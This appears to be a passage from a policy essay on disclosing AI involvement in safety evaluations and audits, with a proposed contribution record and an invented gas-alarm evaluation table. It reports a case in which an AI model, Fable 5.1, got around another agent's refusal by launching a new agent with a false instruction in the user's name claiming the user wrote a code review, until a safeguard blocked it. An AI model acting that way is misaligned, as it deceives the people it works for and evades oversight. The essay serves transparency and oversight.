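An outside auditor can find weaknesses that a developer missed or preferred not to dwell on. For example, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic also shared non-public material with METR, and an appendix describes how the review worked (METR, 2026).

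METR could criticise the argument by reading it, but an auditor needs the transcript to criticise a grade. When there are thousands of transcripts, the auditor also needs to know which ones no person has read. A methods appendix is a good place for auditors to declare their own AI use too. If an auditor asks Claude to look for gaps in Anthropic's report, the audit is less independent than it appears, even if every auditor is honest and competent.

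Officials have even less direct access to the evidence. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after security incidents and reported three cases. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the review covered, and whether there were only three incidents. A natural next question is who read the runs. If a Claude model did most of the reading, the three reported cases are only the ones that Claude recognised.

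California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. AI's role in the assessments is not among the required disclosures. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that credited experts with grading that an AI model did might break it. Simply not mentioning the AI model's role would be much harder to challenge.

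A duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents or hire an auditor reveals hidden AI use only if it also covers how the developer or auditor did the work. Anyone applying New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or the White House accord of September 2026 should check whether its duties cover this. One sentence would be enough if it required developers and auditors to state which steps of an assessment an AI carried out and how that AI is related to the model under assessment.

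### A minimal contribution record

A record of every AI-written line would be too long for anyone to read. It is enough to cover contributions that could change a score, a pass mark or the choice of results that readers see. For each one, the record needs to state:

1. what the AI did, and whether it was polishing, drafting or judging
2. the model and version, and its relation to the model under test
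3. what a person checked, and what the check found
4. where the prompts, outputs and code changes are.

Staff should fill it in as they work, because later impressions are unreliable. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of major research contributions by Mythos Preview didn't hold up. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

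A person should also confirm who did what, instead of leaving that to the model. Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review that the user hadn't written. A second AI agent refused to act without the user's own order. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with an instruction in the user's name that included "I wrote the body and the six inline comments myself". A safeguard blocked the command. Without the safeguard, the project's history would have credited a person with an AI's review.

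Here is the record for an invented evaluation. A developer is testing whether N5, the successor to its model N4, will switch off a gas alarm to finish a maintenance job. The developer will release N5 for industrial use if it switches off the alarm in at most 4 of 400 runs.

| Step | AI contribution | Human check and result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | None | Two staff members set it before the first run |
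| Scenarios | N4 drafted 360 of the 400 (staff wrote 40) | One person read all 360 and rewrote 22 |
| Test software | N5 repaired the code that records whether the alarm is on | One engineer read the change and repeated 20 runs with separate logging; all 20 matched |
| Grading | N4 judged all 400 runs and found 3 failures | Two people graded 80 of the 397 passes, chosen at random, without seeing N4's reasons; they found 2 more failures |
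| Report | N4 drafted the summary of results | The test lead checked every number against the data |
| Conclusion | None | The test lead wrote it |

(The full version would also give exact model versions and the location of the logs.)

Without the record, the developer could report 3 failures in 400 runs, and N5 would pass. The record also shows the 2 failures that people found, so readers can see that N5 failed at least 5 times. The real number is probably higher. Two failures in 80 suggests about 10 among all 397 runs that N4 passed, for a total of about 13, although a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. The developer should have people grade the other 317 before anyone decides whether N5 can work near a gas alarm.

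An auditor with only one day should probably start with the test software. It is the only step in which the model under test did any of the work, and a fault there could affect all 400 runs, including the ones that people graded. Twenty matching runs offer some reassurance, but a fault that affected 5% of runs would have a 36% chance of appearing in none of them.
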